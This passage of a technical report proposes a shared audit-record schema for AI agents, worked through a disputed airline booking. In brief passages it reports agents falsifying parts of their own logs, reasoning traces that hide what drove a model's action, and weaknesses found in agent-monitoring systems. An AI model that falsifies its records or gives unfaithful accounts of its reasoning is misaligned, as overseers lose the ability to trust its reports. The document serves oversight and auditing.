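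The first step works best with a precise question. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The agent asks before it buys" specifies almost none of this. "Every non-refundable ticket that the agent bought in November had the user's earlier approval" specifies much more, and it gives the committee a list of fields: the type of action, the refund terms, the time of purchase, and the approval and its time.

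A field can also be present but contain too little information. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) drafted rules on agents' permissions that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted. Zhao points out that the working group's version requires seven items in every audit record, including the action the agent requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. If a firm limits whom its agent may email, an auditor could have a record of every email and still be unable to check whether any of them kept to the limit. Nian and colleagues describe such an action as covered but not recoverable.

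The fourth step matters because an empty field is ambiguous. Tallam argues that an auditor must be able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened, and the same is true of a single field. Six codes would probably be enough.

| Reason code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `none` | The software checked, and there was nothing to record |
| `not_applicable` | The field cannot apply to this type of action |
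| `not_supported` | The software does not record this |
| `not_disclosed` | Another company has the value and did not supply it |
| `withheld` | The operator has the value and removed it from this copy |
| `error` | The software tried to record the value and failed |

### Thirteen fields and a worked record

The core below is an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Field | What it contains | Question that needs it |
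|---|---|---|
| `schema` | Versions of the core, the code lists and any profile | All |
| `ids` | Identifiers for the record, the task and the preceding action | What followed from what? |
| `time` | When the action began, in universal time | What followed from what? |
| `operator` | Legal name of the organisation that ran the agent | Who acted? |
| `agent` | Identifier of the running agent | Who acted? |
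| `model` | Model requested, model used, and configuration | With which model version? |
| `authority` | Original task, latest request, who gave each, and the credential used | Under whose authority? |
| `approval` | Who approved, when and how, and what they saw | Under whose authority? |
| `action` | Type of action, as a code | All |
| `call` | The exact tool call | All |
| `target` | System contacted, its owner, and the final destination if known | On whose system? |
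| `outcome` | Result, reason for any refusal, whether the action was live or simulated, and the tool's response | What was refused? |
| `sources` | Messages, files and earlier results that the software gave the model | What followed from what? |

The `sources` field lists only what the software around a model supplied to it, because that software doesn't know which parts influenced the next action. Even this limited field can be resource-intensive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes links between an action and its inputs as the log data that takes the most resources to record and search at scale. To keep the lists short, each record could include only the items added since the previous record.

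This is how the airline's agent would record the ticket in the flight example. The names and values are invented, and the task identifier is shortened.

```json
{
  "schema": ["core-1.0", "actions-2026-11", "travel-1.0"],
  "ids": { "record": "air-88213", "task": "7c1e...",
           "parent": "agy-20455" },
  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:11Z",
  "operator": "Example Air Ltd",
  "agent": "tickets.airline.example/run-5571",
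  "model": {
    "requested": "vendor-c-4",
    "used": { "empty": "not_disclosed" },
    "config": "cfg-118"
  },
  "authority": {
    "task": { "empty": "not_disclosed" },
    "request": "One seat, LHR-JFK, any cabin",
    "from": "Fare Finder Ltd",
    "credential": "key-302"
  },
  "approval": { "empty": "none" },
  "action": "contract.ticket",
  "call": "TKT_ISSUE route=LHR-JFK class=J passenger=[withheld]",
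  "target": {
    "system": "Example Air ticketing",
    "owner": "Example Air Ltd",
    "final": { "empty": "not_applicable" }
  },
  "outcome": {
    "result": "as_requested",
    "mode": "live",
    "response": "Order ZQ4M8T, class J, non-refundable"
  },
  "sources": ["agy-20455/message", "fares-2026-11-03"],
  "travel": { "refundable": false, "price": "2140.00 GBP" }
}
```

The fare limit was missing when the request reached the airline. To find out whose agent dropped it, an auditor could check the agency's record of the same booking, which would contain the request the agency received. Since the agency is a suspect, the auditor would compare its record with what the user's agent recorded sending.

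`as_requested` is correct here, even though the user never wanted the ticket, because the result is relative to the request in the same record. The committee has to write that into the definition. Otherwise one vendor will compare the ticket with the agency's request and another with the user's.

The empty approval field means the airline's agent asked nobody to accept the non-refundable terms. Only the record from the user's own agent could show whether she saw them.

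### Required or optional fields

Optional fields make a schema easier to adopt, which is partly how HL7 version 2 spread. But 15 optional fields, each either filled or empty, allow 2^15, or 32,768, different patterns in conforming records. If an auditor's rule needs three of those fields, only one pattern in eight has all three. Vendors won't choose patterns at random, but even if each field were present in 90% of records, independently of the others, only 73% of records (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would have all three.

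Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record of how agents produced a piece of software. They want it to show which models and tools were involved and whether a person reviewed the result, but they make the fields for models, tools and reviewers optional. For a code change, seven of the record's main fields are optional, so a record can include any of 128 combinations of them. They require the name of an accountable person. They warn that a valid signature doesn't show that the claims in a record are true.

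Requiring every core field, with a reason code when it is empty, lets an auditor count gaps by vendor and by cause, though it doesn't prevent them. A vendor that enters `not_supported` in every approval field has at least disclosed a missing feature, which a customer can consider before buying.

Required fields have a weakness too, because a developer who has no value to enter may enter a default. One sign of this is a field with the same value in nearly every record. Suppose one vendor's agents make 10,000 purchases and 9,990 of the records have `not_applicable` under `approval`. Any purchase can have an approval, so the code is wrong in all 9,990. If the value were `none`, the records could be accurate, but an auditor would have good reason to test a few.

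Some fields should have one dominant value. For example, nearly all of an airline's bookings will be live rather than simulated. The committee should therefore write down the rough distribution it expects for each field before it sees any data, so that a vendor can't explain away an odd result afterwards.

### Broad or narrow types of action

Vendors can apply a short list of action types more consistently, but a long list is more useful for searching. A two-part code offers some of each benefit. In `contract.ticket`, the first part comes from a list of ten broad types: read, change, delete, send, pay, contract, delegate, run code, change access, and other. The second part is narrower, and software that doesn't recognise it can still use the first.

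Broad types work badly for agents that do most things through one tool. In the coding tasks that *Agent Flight Recorder* replayed, 47% of the events were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A shell command can list files or delete them. If vendors labeled every shell command "run code", almost half of these events would share a type that doesn't indicate their effects. A better rule is to label an action by its effect where the software can determine it, and to use "run code" only for the rest. The exact command remains in `call` either way.

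An auditor can detect types that are too broad by looking for one that covers most of a vendor's records. Types that are too narrow lead vendors to classify the same action differently. If three vendors run the same test booking and record it as a purchase, a reservation and an order, the committee should merge the three types or define them better.

New kinds of action will appear after the committee publishes its list. If agents start creating other agents and the November 2026 list has no code for it, vendors would record `other` and describe the action in words. Once several vendors have used similar words, the committee could add `delegate.create_agent` to a list dated March 2027. The committee should never change the meaning of an old code or reuse a retired one, because each record refers to the list that was current when the software wrote it.

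Old records should keep their original codes, since editing them would break any hash chain. The committee can publish a table that matches old codes and descriptions to new ones. An auditor who ignores this table will see what looks like a sudden rise in agent creation in March 2027, when only the codes changed. A growing share of records coded `other` is an earlier sign that the list is out of date.

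### Codes or free text

Coded values suit anything an auditor wants to count or compare. Kainan and Hershman explain that policy software can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing two fields, but can't use that method to check whether a code change met a requirement written in prose. The operator, the type of action and the outcome should therefore have fixed values or identifiers. The request and the tool call should keep their original wording, because a coded value for "find me something cheap" would already be an interpretation.

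A field with too few restrictions on its values soon contains `ok`, `OK`, `done` and `success`, all meaning the same thing. Limiting the field to too few codes produces many `other` values, with the real information in the text beside them.

Even a yes-or-no field, such as one for approval, can be too crude. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm's agent emails a file to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the file, issued by its separate authorization server. The server has no record of such a permission, so the email broke the policy, but logging `approved: yes` would have hidden the violation. According to the July text of the IETF (2026) draft, too, a confirmation in an interface does not by itself amount to authorization.

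The approval field needs at least three codes: one for a confirmation in the agent's own interface, one for a permission a separate system issued for this action, and one for a general permission someone gave earlier. The record keeps the exact text the person saw.

`verified` would be a poor outcome code for a similar reason. Shi and DiFranzo ask developers who use the word to say who or what did the checking, what the evidence was, and how independent the checker was of the agent. `outcome` should likewise contain the tool's own response rather than the agent's description of it, because an agent that misread an error message would otherwise pass its mistake on to the auditor.

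### One schema or a core with profiles

A single schema for every industry would need fields for refund terms, drug doses and share prices, and most records would leave most of them empty. A small core of shared fields, with a profile of extra fields for each sector, avoids this. In the worked record, the travel profile adds the refund terms and the price.

The case for a single schema is that one task can span several sectors. Booking a flight involves travel data, payment data and, if the passenger needs a wheelchair, health data. If the travel profile stores the price in pounds as `2140.00` and the payments profile stores it in pence as `214000`, an auditor's software could report a difference of more than £200,000.

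Two rules would limit the damage. First, a profile may add fields or tighten the core's rules, but may not relax or redefine them. Second, when two profiles need the same information, the committee defines it once for both. If the same fact appears under different names in several profiles, that is a sign the committee has neglected the second rule.

### Intent and reasoning

Several formats record an agent's "intent", but the word's meaning varies, so a common schema should avoid it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses it for the task or instruction behind an action. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses it for the tool call that the model proposed, and Kainan and Hershman use it for a short description of the goal. The core above puts the instruction under `authority` and the proposed call under `call`. If the surrounding software changed a call before running it, the record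 needs both versions.

The remaining candidate is the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. Sources disagree on whether to log it. In international guidance on agents from 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes jointly ask developers to record reasoning traces, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves these traces out on the grounds that they are unstable, private and sometimes barred by contract.

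A reasoning trace that includes an instruction from a web page could lead an investigator directly to the cause of an incident. But the trace helps only if the written reasoning reflects what drove the action, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions doing so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned using the hint less than 20% of the time. Researchers have also found similar problems without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with written reasoning that can't have been right both times. Its own tests also found actions that a reader could not have predicted from the reasoning.

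Reasoning that looks responsible can also mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested older models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. On what the paper calls opposing sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. Without the original instruction, a reader would not have known that the model had replaced its task. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. These results are a strong argument for recording the instruction, whatever the committee decides about reasoning.

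Other results are more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in the reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models, steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics problems the figure was 54%. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or hold back, which is closer to an agent's work. The content of the model's reasoning had a modest but reliable effect on its decisions. Simpler tests exaggerated this effect because disrupting the format of the reasoning alone changed the model's behaviour.

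Many of these experiments used short questions, and several used older models, so they don't give an error rate for an agent that books flights. Long tasks may need more reasoning and therefore produce more faithful traces. The results still rule out treating a trace as proof of why an agent acted. A trace is better used as a lead for an investigator to check against the actions and their sources.

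Many operators couldn't log the full reasoning anyway. The table is based on vendors' documentation from late 2026, or from 2025 for gpt-oss.

| Models | Full reasoning | Summary | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 5 and later | Never | On request | No readable text; an encrypted copy |
| OpenAI's current GPT models | Never | On request | No readable text |
| gpt-oss, which anyone can download from OpenAI | Yes | Not needed | Full text |

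According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries. An auditor who reads one is therefore reading one model's account of another model's written reasoning, and that reasoning may itself omit some of what drove the action. If an operator tries to get around this by asking Claude to include its reasoning in its answer, Claude may refuse.

OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning when a customer chooses not to have responses stored. Both companies supply the encrypted text so that a model can continue its work in a later request. An operator could keep it as evidence, but an auditor would need the vendor's help to read it.

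Reasoning summaries haven't always been reliable either. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about its older o3 models, a reply described missing summaries as known and expected behaviour, particularly when the request included tools, as requests from agents usually do.

Full access to a model's chain of thought brings different problems. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the raw text to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. A field containing that text would need tighter access controls than the rest of the record.

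Many operators have no access to reasoning, so it fails the second step of the procedure and doesn't belong in the core. It could go in a separate profile for incident investigations, with a code that distinguishes full text, a vendor's summary and an encrypted copy. The profile should also identify the model that wrote any summary. Summaries that only restate the tool call would add storage costs without helping investigators.

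### Content or hashes

A hash can confirm that two files or messages match but doesn't reveal their content, so it suits some fields better than others. Hashes work well in Zhao's email example because two systems handled the same file and kept separate records. The firm's mail gateway hashes every attachment it delivers, and the agent's log contains a hash of the file the agent attached. If the two hashes match, the auditor knows that the gateway delivered that file, although neither log contains it. A match alone would not settle the flight dispute, because the refund depends on what a message said.

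Two companies can also compute different hashes for the same request. One might store it as `{"cabin":"any","seats":1}` and the other as `{"seats":1,"cabin":"any"}`. The order of the fields makes no difference to the booking, but it changes the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by converting each event to a binary format with a fixed field order and fixed rules for numbers before hashing it. A shared schema needs a similar rule, or auditors will mistake formatting differences for tampering.

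The committee has to decide for each field whether to log the content or a hash of it. Limits, prices, refund terms and recipients should be readable, because disputes are often about them. Adding a secret random value before hashing would stop outsiders from guessing such short values from their hashes, but the auditor would then need the secret, and the operator could lose it as easily as the text. For access tokens, the IETF draft recommends logging an identifier or a hash, never the full token, because anyone who reads the log might be able to use a full token.

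Long messages and files can stay outside the record, which should then contain a hash of the content, the name of whoever holds it, and the date until which they will keep it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event with a separate key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. This protects the rest only if the auditor receives individual keys, because anyone with the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

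A hash looks the same whether or not the text behind it still exists. An auditor can estimate how much text is missing by picking 50 hashes at random and asking the operator for the texts. If the operator can produce only 40, roughly a fifth of the hashed texts are probably unavailable to the auditor.

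## Linking one task's records across organisations

The core record includes a task identifier, but an auditor can use it to link companies' records only if every company involved receives the same value and logs it. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on whatever else the records have in common, such as the stolen credentials and hostname in the Hugging Face case.

### What Trace Context carries

Web services already have a standard way to pass an identifier along. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a header, which is a line of extra information attached to a web request. In the flight example, the user's agent could attach this one to its request to the agency's agent:

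```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b2d84f6399e0c4417ab35d28-51f0a7c3e96b2d04-01
```

The header begins with its version, `00`. The longer value identifies the task, and the shorter one identifies this request. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded the request. When the agency's agent contacts the airline's, it keeps the task value and replaces the request value with one for the new request.

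The header doesn't show who sent the request, on whose behalf, or what the sender was allowed to do. A second header, `tracestate`, can hold up to 32 entries from tracing vendors, but W3C forbids personal information in either header, so an operator can't add the user's name.

Anyone can copy an identifier into another request, so a match doesn't prove that two records belong together. W3C warns that an attacker could forge enough duplicates to make monitoring data unusable. An auditor should therefore check that the times, targets and contents also fit.

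Random identifiers make accidental duplicates much less likely. The task value has 128 bits, and OpenTelemetry describes a draft of the next version with a flag to indicate that at least 56 of them are random. If only those 56 bits varied, there would be an even chance of at least one duplicate after about 316 million tasks. That isn't many for a whole industry, so a shared schema should require all 128 bits to be random.

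### The IETF draft's audit context

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party record its own behaviour and pass an "audit context" along with each request. Their draft suggests carrying it in headers such as these:

| What the auditor needs to know | Trace Context | Proposed audit context |
|---|---|---|
| Which task is this? | Task value | `Audit-Trace-ID` |
| What came before? | Request value | `Audit-Parent-ID` |
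| Who is acting? | Nothing | `Audit-Actor` |
| On whose behalf? | Nothing | `Audit-On-Behalf-Of` |
| Who passed the task along? | Nothing | `Audit-Delegation-Chain` |
| What may the agent do now? | Nothing | `Audit-Auth-State` |

The same information could instead go in one combined header or in the access token that the agent presents to a service. The September revision lists the headers only as possible future work and leaves open how they would fit with Trace Context and OpenTelemetry. Like the Agent Audit Trail, it is an individual draft, and it expires in March 2027.

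The records themselves come in several types, which share the task identifier.

| Record | Who writes it | What it could contain in the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The user's side | Her request for a cheap flight, and any screen she confirmed |
| Delegation | The agent that hands over the task | Permission for the agency's agent to book one seat at the lowest fare |
| Authorization transition | Any of the parties | Her approval of a non-refundable ticket |
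| Action | The agent that acts | The call that issued the ticket |
| Service | The outside service | The request as it arrived, and the order number |

The draft describes service records in its overview but omits them from its formal list of record types. The list should include them because they show the request a service received, while an agent's own record shows only what the agent reports sending.

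The delegation record below is adapted from one of the draft's examples. It covers the handoff from the user's agent to the agency's.

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-02",
  "trace_id": "7c1e...",
  "parent_id": "int-01",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant.vendor-a.example" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "fares.agency.example" },
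  "scope": ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": {
    "fare": "lowest",
    "expires_at": "2026-11-03T10:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

`parent_id` points to the interaction record that contains the user's request. The draft's example has only one constraint, an expiry time, and this report adds the fare limit. A shared schema would need agreed names for common limits, or the three companies could describe the same fare limit in three ways.

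An authorization transition record shows what an agent could do before and after a change, what triggered the change, and who was responsible. In the draft's example, a user's approval lets an agent that could only read a calendar write to it as well. An auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying these records in order. This matters most for agents that run for weeks, such as one that orders a company's supplies, because a later approval doesn't justify a purchase the agent has already made.

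### Three handoffs

The flight request passes from the user to her agent, then to the agency's agent, and then to the airline's. An auditor can find out who lost the fare limit by reading the records in that order until the limit disappears.

| Record | If the limit is there | If the limit is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request to her agent | Check the next record | She never set a limit |
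| What her agent sent to the agency | Check the next record | Her agent dropped it |
| What the agency received | Check the next record | The two companies' records conflict |
| What the agency sent to the airline | Check the next record | The agency's agent dropped it |
| What the airline received | The airline's agent ignored it | The two companies' records conflict |

In the original logs, the limit disappears between her agent's call and the agency's request to the airline. To settle the case, the auditor would need the agency's copy of the request it received. If that copy contains the limit, the agency's agent was at fault. If it doesn't, but her agent's record shows that it sent the limit, the shared identifier proves only that the two records describe the same exchange. The auditor would then need stronger evidence, such as signed messages, to tell which record is accurate.

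The warning that the ticket was non-refundable had to travel in the opposite direction, from the airline's agent back through the agency's agent and the user's own agent to her screen. Each agent should therefore log the replies it receives under the same task identifier as the request. An auditor would need those replies to find out where the warning was lost, because the requests would only show where the fare limit was lost.

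### When the identifier gets lost

If each of the three handoffs keeps the identifier 90% of the time, about 73% of chains stay intact (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Another 24% break once, which leaves the auditor with two groups of joined records, and about 3% break more than once. With ten handoffs, only 35% stay intact. For 95% of three-handoff chains to stay intact, each handoff would have to keep the identifier 98.3% of the time.

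This calculation assumes that breaks happen independently, which is unlikely. If the agency's firewall removes headers it doesn't recognise, every booking through the agency will break at the same point. That makes the fault easier to find, since one test booking would expose it.

Some companies will remove the identifier on purpose. W3C lets a service restart a trace with a new identifier to protect privacy, although it asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that an audit context shows outsiders roughly how big a task is, how it is structured and who took part earlier. A travel agency, for example, may not want airlines to know which assistants send it customers. In their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless value at its boundary, and keep a private table that links this value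 to the original list.

A schema could apply the same idea to restarted traces by requiring any company that replaces a task identifier to log the old and new values together. That single record would be enough to connect the two parts of the trace.

Other companies will never adopt the schema. Under Trace Context, a system that receives no header creates a new identifier, so the trace splits if one company doesn't pass the header on. The best fallback is a reference that the other company already uses. If the agency logs the airline's order number, ZQ4M8T, the airline can find the booking in its own systems, whatever format it uses.

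### Naming an agent that can be copied

A two-part identifier records both the agent as the operator deployed it and the particular run. If the agency runs 40 copies of its booking agent under one shared identifier, an auditor can't tell which copy handled the disputed flight. Giving each copy an unrelated random identifier would fix that, but then she couldn't tell that twelve complaints concern copies of the same agent. The airline's identifier in the worked record, `tickets.airline.example/run-5571`, has both parts. An agent that restarts after a crash would get a new run number and a link to the run it continues.

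Kühlewind and Birkholz base agent identity on existing work on "workloads", the industry's term for running programs. Each workload has an identifier within one organisation's domain and a credential that normally expires quickly. They propose a label that marks a workload as an AI agent, so that a service can tell it from software that a person operates. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It recommends temporary credentials for temporary agents. Since those credentials will often have expired before an audit, the log also needs to record the agent's identifier.

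NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a project to demonstrate how this could work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. It also asked how to connect an agent's actions to a human's authorization. The paper proposes building on existing standards rather than designing a new identifier. These standards include OAuth, which lets one program access another on a user's behalf, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify.

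The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by one of its co-authors. The NCCoE has since published a summary of them, but NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* indicates that the project's scope is still open. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI".)

Even if the project goes ahead, its first stage wouldn't help much with the flight. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside businesses and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, and the agency would probably class the user's assistant as one. Consumer agents are also harder to identify. NIST notes that a company may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the user has given the agent her password. The airline's log would then contain only her name, and an auditor could conclude that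 she bought the ticket herself.

### Clocks and sub-agents

Companies' clocks may differ even when they all log in universal time. Suppose the agency's log shows it sent a request at 09:14:09 and got the reply at 09:14:13, while the airline's log shows the request arrived at 09:14:05 and the reply left at 09:14:06. The request can't have arrived before the agency sent it, so the airline's clock is at least four seconds behind the agency's. The reply can't have left after the agency received it, so the difference is at most seven seconds. An auditor can make this correction only if the records already identify the two entries as the same exchange, which is another reason to record the preceding action as well as the time.

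Sub-agents also complicate the order of actions because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, delegation can branch and merge. The agency's agent might start three sub-agents to search three airlines, then compare the results and choose a fare. That choice has three preceding actions, but Trace Context, the IETF draft's examples and the worked core record each have room for only one. The schema should therefore accept a list of preceding actions. Otherwise the software would have to record only one of the three searches, and an auditor might never see that another had found a cheaper seat.

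### What patient matching shows

In US healthcare, records from different organisations have no shared patient identifier. For decades, Congress has restricted federal work on a universal patient number through a clause in its annual spending bills. According to Patient ID Now, a coalition that wants the clause repealed, the House of Representatives dropped it from its version of the bill for each fiscal year from 2020 to 2023. The clause survived, and in April the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) reported that the coalition was asking Congress to drop it from the 2027 bill.

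Hospitals match patients by name, date of birth, address and similar details. A deterministic method requires chosen fields to agree exactly. A probabilistic method calculates how likely it is that two records belong to the same person, giving more weight to an unusual surname than to a common one. Names can be weak evidence. Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research and policy organisation, reports that one Houston health system had 2,488 records for people called Maria Garcia, 231 of them with the same date of birth. Many of those 231 probably belonged to the same woman.

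An auditor could use the probabilistic method on agent logs. Suppose the airline issued 10,000 tickets on the day of the disputed booking, and the auditor wants the one that answers the agency's request. These are assumed rates of agreement:

| Field | Correct ticket agrees | Unrelated ticket agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 99% | 1% |
| Time, to the minute | 90% | 0.1% |
| Number of passengers | 99% | 50% |

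The correct ticket would agree on all three fields 88% of the time (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99), so the auditor would miss it 12% of the time. Among the 9,999 unrelated tickets, an average of 0.05 would also agree on all three. A ticket that matches therefore has about a 95% chance of being the correct one (0.88 ÷ 0.93). That may be good enough for a lead, but about one accusation in twenty would be wrong. The calculation treats the fields as independent. The method would do worse during a fare sale, when many people might buy the same route in the same minute.

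In practice, match rates for patient records vary widely. Pew Charitable Trusts cites an estimate that rates within a single healthcare facility can be as low as 80%, and research that found rates as low as 50% between organisations, even when they used the same vendor's software. Healthcare IT News' *GAO's latest report on patient matching* gives the same 50% figure from a 2014 study, but this may be the same research, so it adds little support.

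Organisations can match far more records when they cooperate. Intermountain Healthcare originally matched only 10% of records when it exchanged data with the University of Utah. Cleaning and standardising its data raised the rate above 60%, and working with the university to adjust the matching method raised it to 95%. But several of the people consulted by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said that no single measure would solve the problem.

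Most organisations can't measure their own match rate accurately, because they don't know which records should have matched. For *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had people review 62,000 pairs of patient records from four sources in Indiana to establish which were true matches. Two reviewers judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Depending on the source and the patients' age group, the software being tested found 70% to 97% of the true matches, and at least 88% of the matches it declared were correct. It did worst where details were missing or inconsistent.

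Agent logs could have a similar bias. Vendors that leave many fields empty would have fewer of their records matched, so a regulator who counted complaints only in matched records could make the least careful vendors look the safest. Testers could check for this by running bookings whose correct links they already know.

### The cost of a wrong link

A false join connects records that don't belong together, and a missed join leaves related records apart. In healthcare, both can be dangerous. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes how staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order. That was a human error, but software that merges two patients' records can show a doctor the same wrong instruction. A missed join can hide an allergy or lead a hospital to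 repeat a test. A children's hospital in Dallas found that duplicate records cost it an average of $96 each. Healthcare organisations mostly try to avoid false joins, so missed ones are more common, according to Pew Charitable Trusts.

A false join between agent logs could put the blame for the ticket on the wrong company or show the user another passenger's booking. A missed join could leave the user without a refund because nobody can show who lost the fare limit. An investigator can tolerate some false joins because they will check each lead, but a regulator about to impose a fine can't. Any file that combines several companies' records should therefore state whether each link comes from a shared identifier or from matching, and how likely each matched link is to be correct.

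### The case against one identifier for everything

A permanent number for every user or agent would make most of this matching unnecessary. But an airline, a pharmacy and a bank could then compare logs and discover that they serve the same person, and so could anyone who stole those logs. Supporters of a national patient number have a privacy argument for it too, since mismatches can put one patient's details in another's record.

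Even a temporary identifier carries some risk, though people disagree about how much. W3C calls the privacy concerns about its task identifier "theoretical rather than practical". Kühlewind and Birkholz reject that view for audit data, because companies already use similar traces to profile accounts and attackers can use them to study a target. The risk depends largely on how long an identifier lasts. One that covers a single booking reveals little about the user, but a purchasing agent that kept the same task identifier for a month would show every supplier which orders belonged together. A schema should therefore define where a task ends, perhaps at each new order, and require a new random identifier for the next one.

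Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest two other ways to protect the task identifier: encrypting it so that only chosen auditors can read it, or giving each service a different identifier where nobody needs to link the services' records.

The agent's own identifier is harder to limit, because an auditor may need to find all of the agent's actions over a year. A schema could give each service a different identifier for the same agent, so that an airline and a pharmacy couldn't match the agent by comparing logs. An auditor could still match the records using the operator's table of the agent's identifiers, if the operator has kept the table and agrees to share it.

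## Deciding who writes, keeps and reads the records

An auditor can use a shared identifier to compare two companies' records of the same request, but may then have to decide which company to believe. That decision depends on who wrote each record, who has controlled it since, and whether the auditor received all of it.

### Three possible writers

When the travel agency's agent asks the airline's agent for a ticket, at least three parties could record the request. The agency's agent could log it. So could the agency's gateway, a program that the agent's outgoing tool calls pass through. The airline could also log the request when it arrives.

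| Writer | What its record can show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's agent | What the agent reported doing | Anything the agent left out or got wrong |
| The agency's gateway | The exact request, and any request it blocked | Requests that took another route, and entries the agency deleted |
| The airline | The request as it arrived | Requests the agency blocked, and what the user first asked for |

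The Agent Audit Trail allows an agent to write its own records at the two lowest of five trust levels. Above those, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, that signs records with its own key. Sharif reasons that a separate recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. But in the flight dispute, the agency is a suspect and owns both its agent and its gateway. The gateway's log is therefore good evidence that the agent made a mistake, but much weaker evidence that the agency did nothing wrong. That evidence is stronger if the airline's log agrees, because each company would gain by blaming the other.

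Agents can also tamper with the records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of some of their records. METR's *Updates*, a list of publications from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes an October post arguing that companies should protect their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure. *Updates* also describes a three-week test of internal agent-monitoring systems at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, so a recorder that the agent doesn't control may still be open to attack.

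The thirteen-field core needs a fourteenth field that identifies the program that wrote the record and the company that controls it. Sharif makes a similar field optional and takes an empty one to mean that the agent wrote the record. An auditor then can't tell whether the field was left empty on purpose or by mistake.

### Before and after the action

A log entry that a company writes after refusing a payment doesn't prove that the refusal came in time to stop the payment. Developers who had built on the first version of Sharif's draft pointed out this gap, and revision 01, from August, added the `record_phase` field, which shows when the software wrote each record.

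The software must write a record before it refuses an action or passes it to a person. Systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act must also write a record before any action that moves money, changes an outside system or delegates a task. A second record then gives the result and should refer to the first.

The pairs are useful to an auditor even when one half is missing. If the airline's log shows permission to issue a ticket but no result, the software may have crashed, or the ticket may exist without a record. The auditor can check the reservation system for the ticket. A result without an earlier permission suggests that the agent acted without a check.

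However, the label "before" is only a claim by whoever wrote the record, and a program can write a false label even though the draft forbids it. Sharif's example labels a sanctions check `pre_execution`, but the same record includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could not be measured until the check had finished. This is probably an editing mistake, but it shows why an auditor needs independent evidence of when a record was created.

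### A three-record hash chain

A hash chain makes later edits to a log detectable, because each record contains a digest of the one before. Sharif's formula is:

```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

`JCS` puts the previous record into a standard order and format, `SHA-256` calculates a digest from the result, and `hex` writes that digest as 64 characters. The table shows a simplified log from the airline, with invented four-character digests.

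| Record | Content | Digest of previous record | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request received: one seat, any cabin | None | `4f1a` |
| 2 | Approval of non-refundable terms: none | `4f1a` | `9c03` |
| 3 | Ticket ZQ4M8T issued | `9c03` | `e7b5` |

If the airline later changes record 2 to "Approval of non-refundable terms: passenger", an auditor who recalculates its digest gets `21d8`, but record 3 still contains `9c03`. The auditor knows from this mismatch that somebody changed one of the two records, but can't recover the original text or tell who made the change.

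The last record has no such protection because no later record contains its digest, so the airline could change the order number in record 3 without causing a digest mismatch. To make such a change detectable, Sharif ends each session with a closing record containing a digest of the whole session, and recommends storing a copy of that digest in a separate system.

The chain doesn't help with an action that nobody recorded, either. If the airline's agent found a refundable seat and rejected it without logging it, the three records would still fit together.

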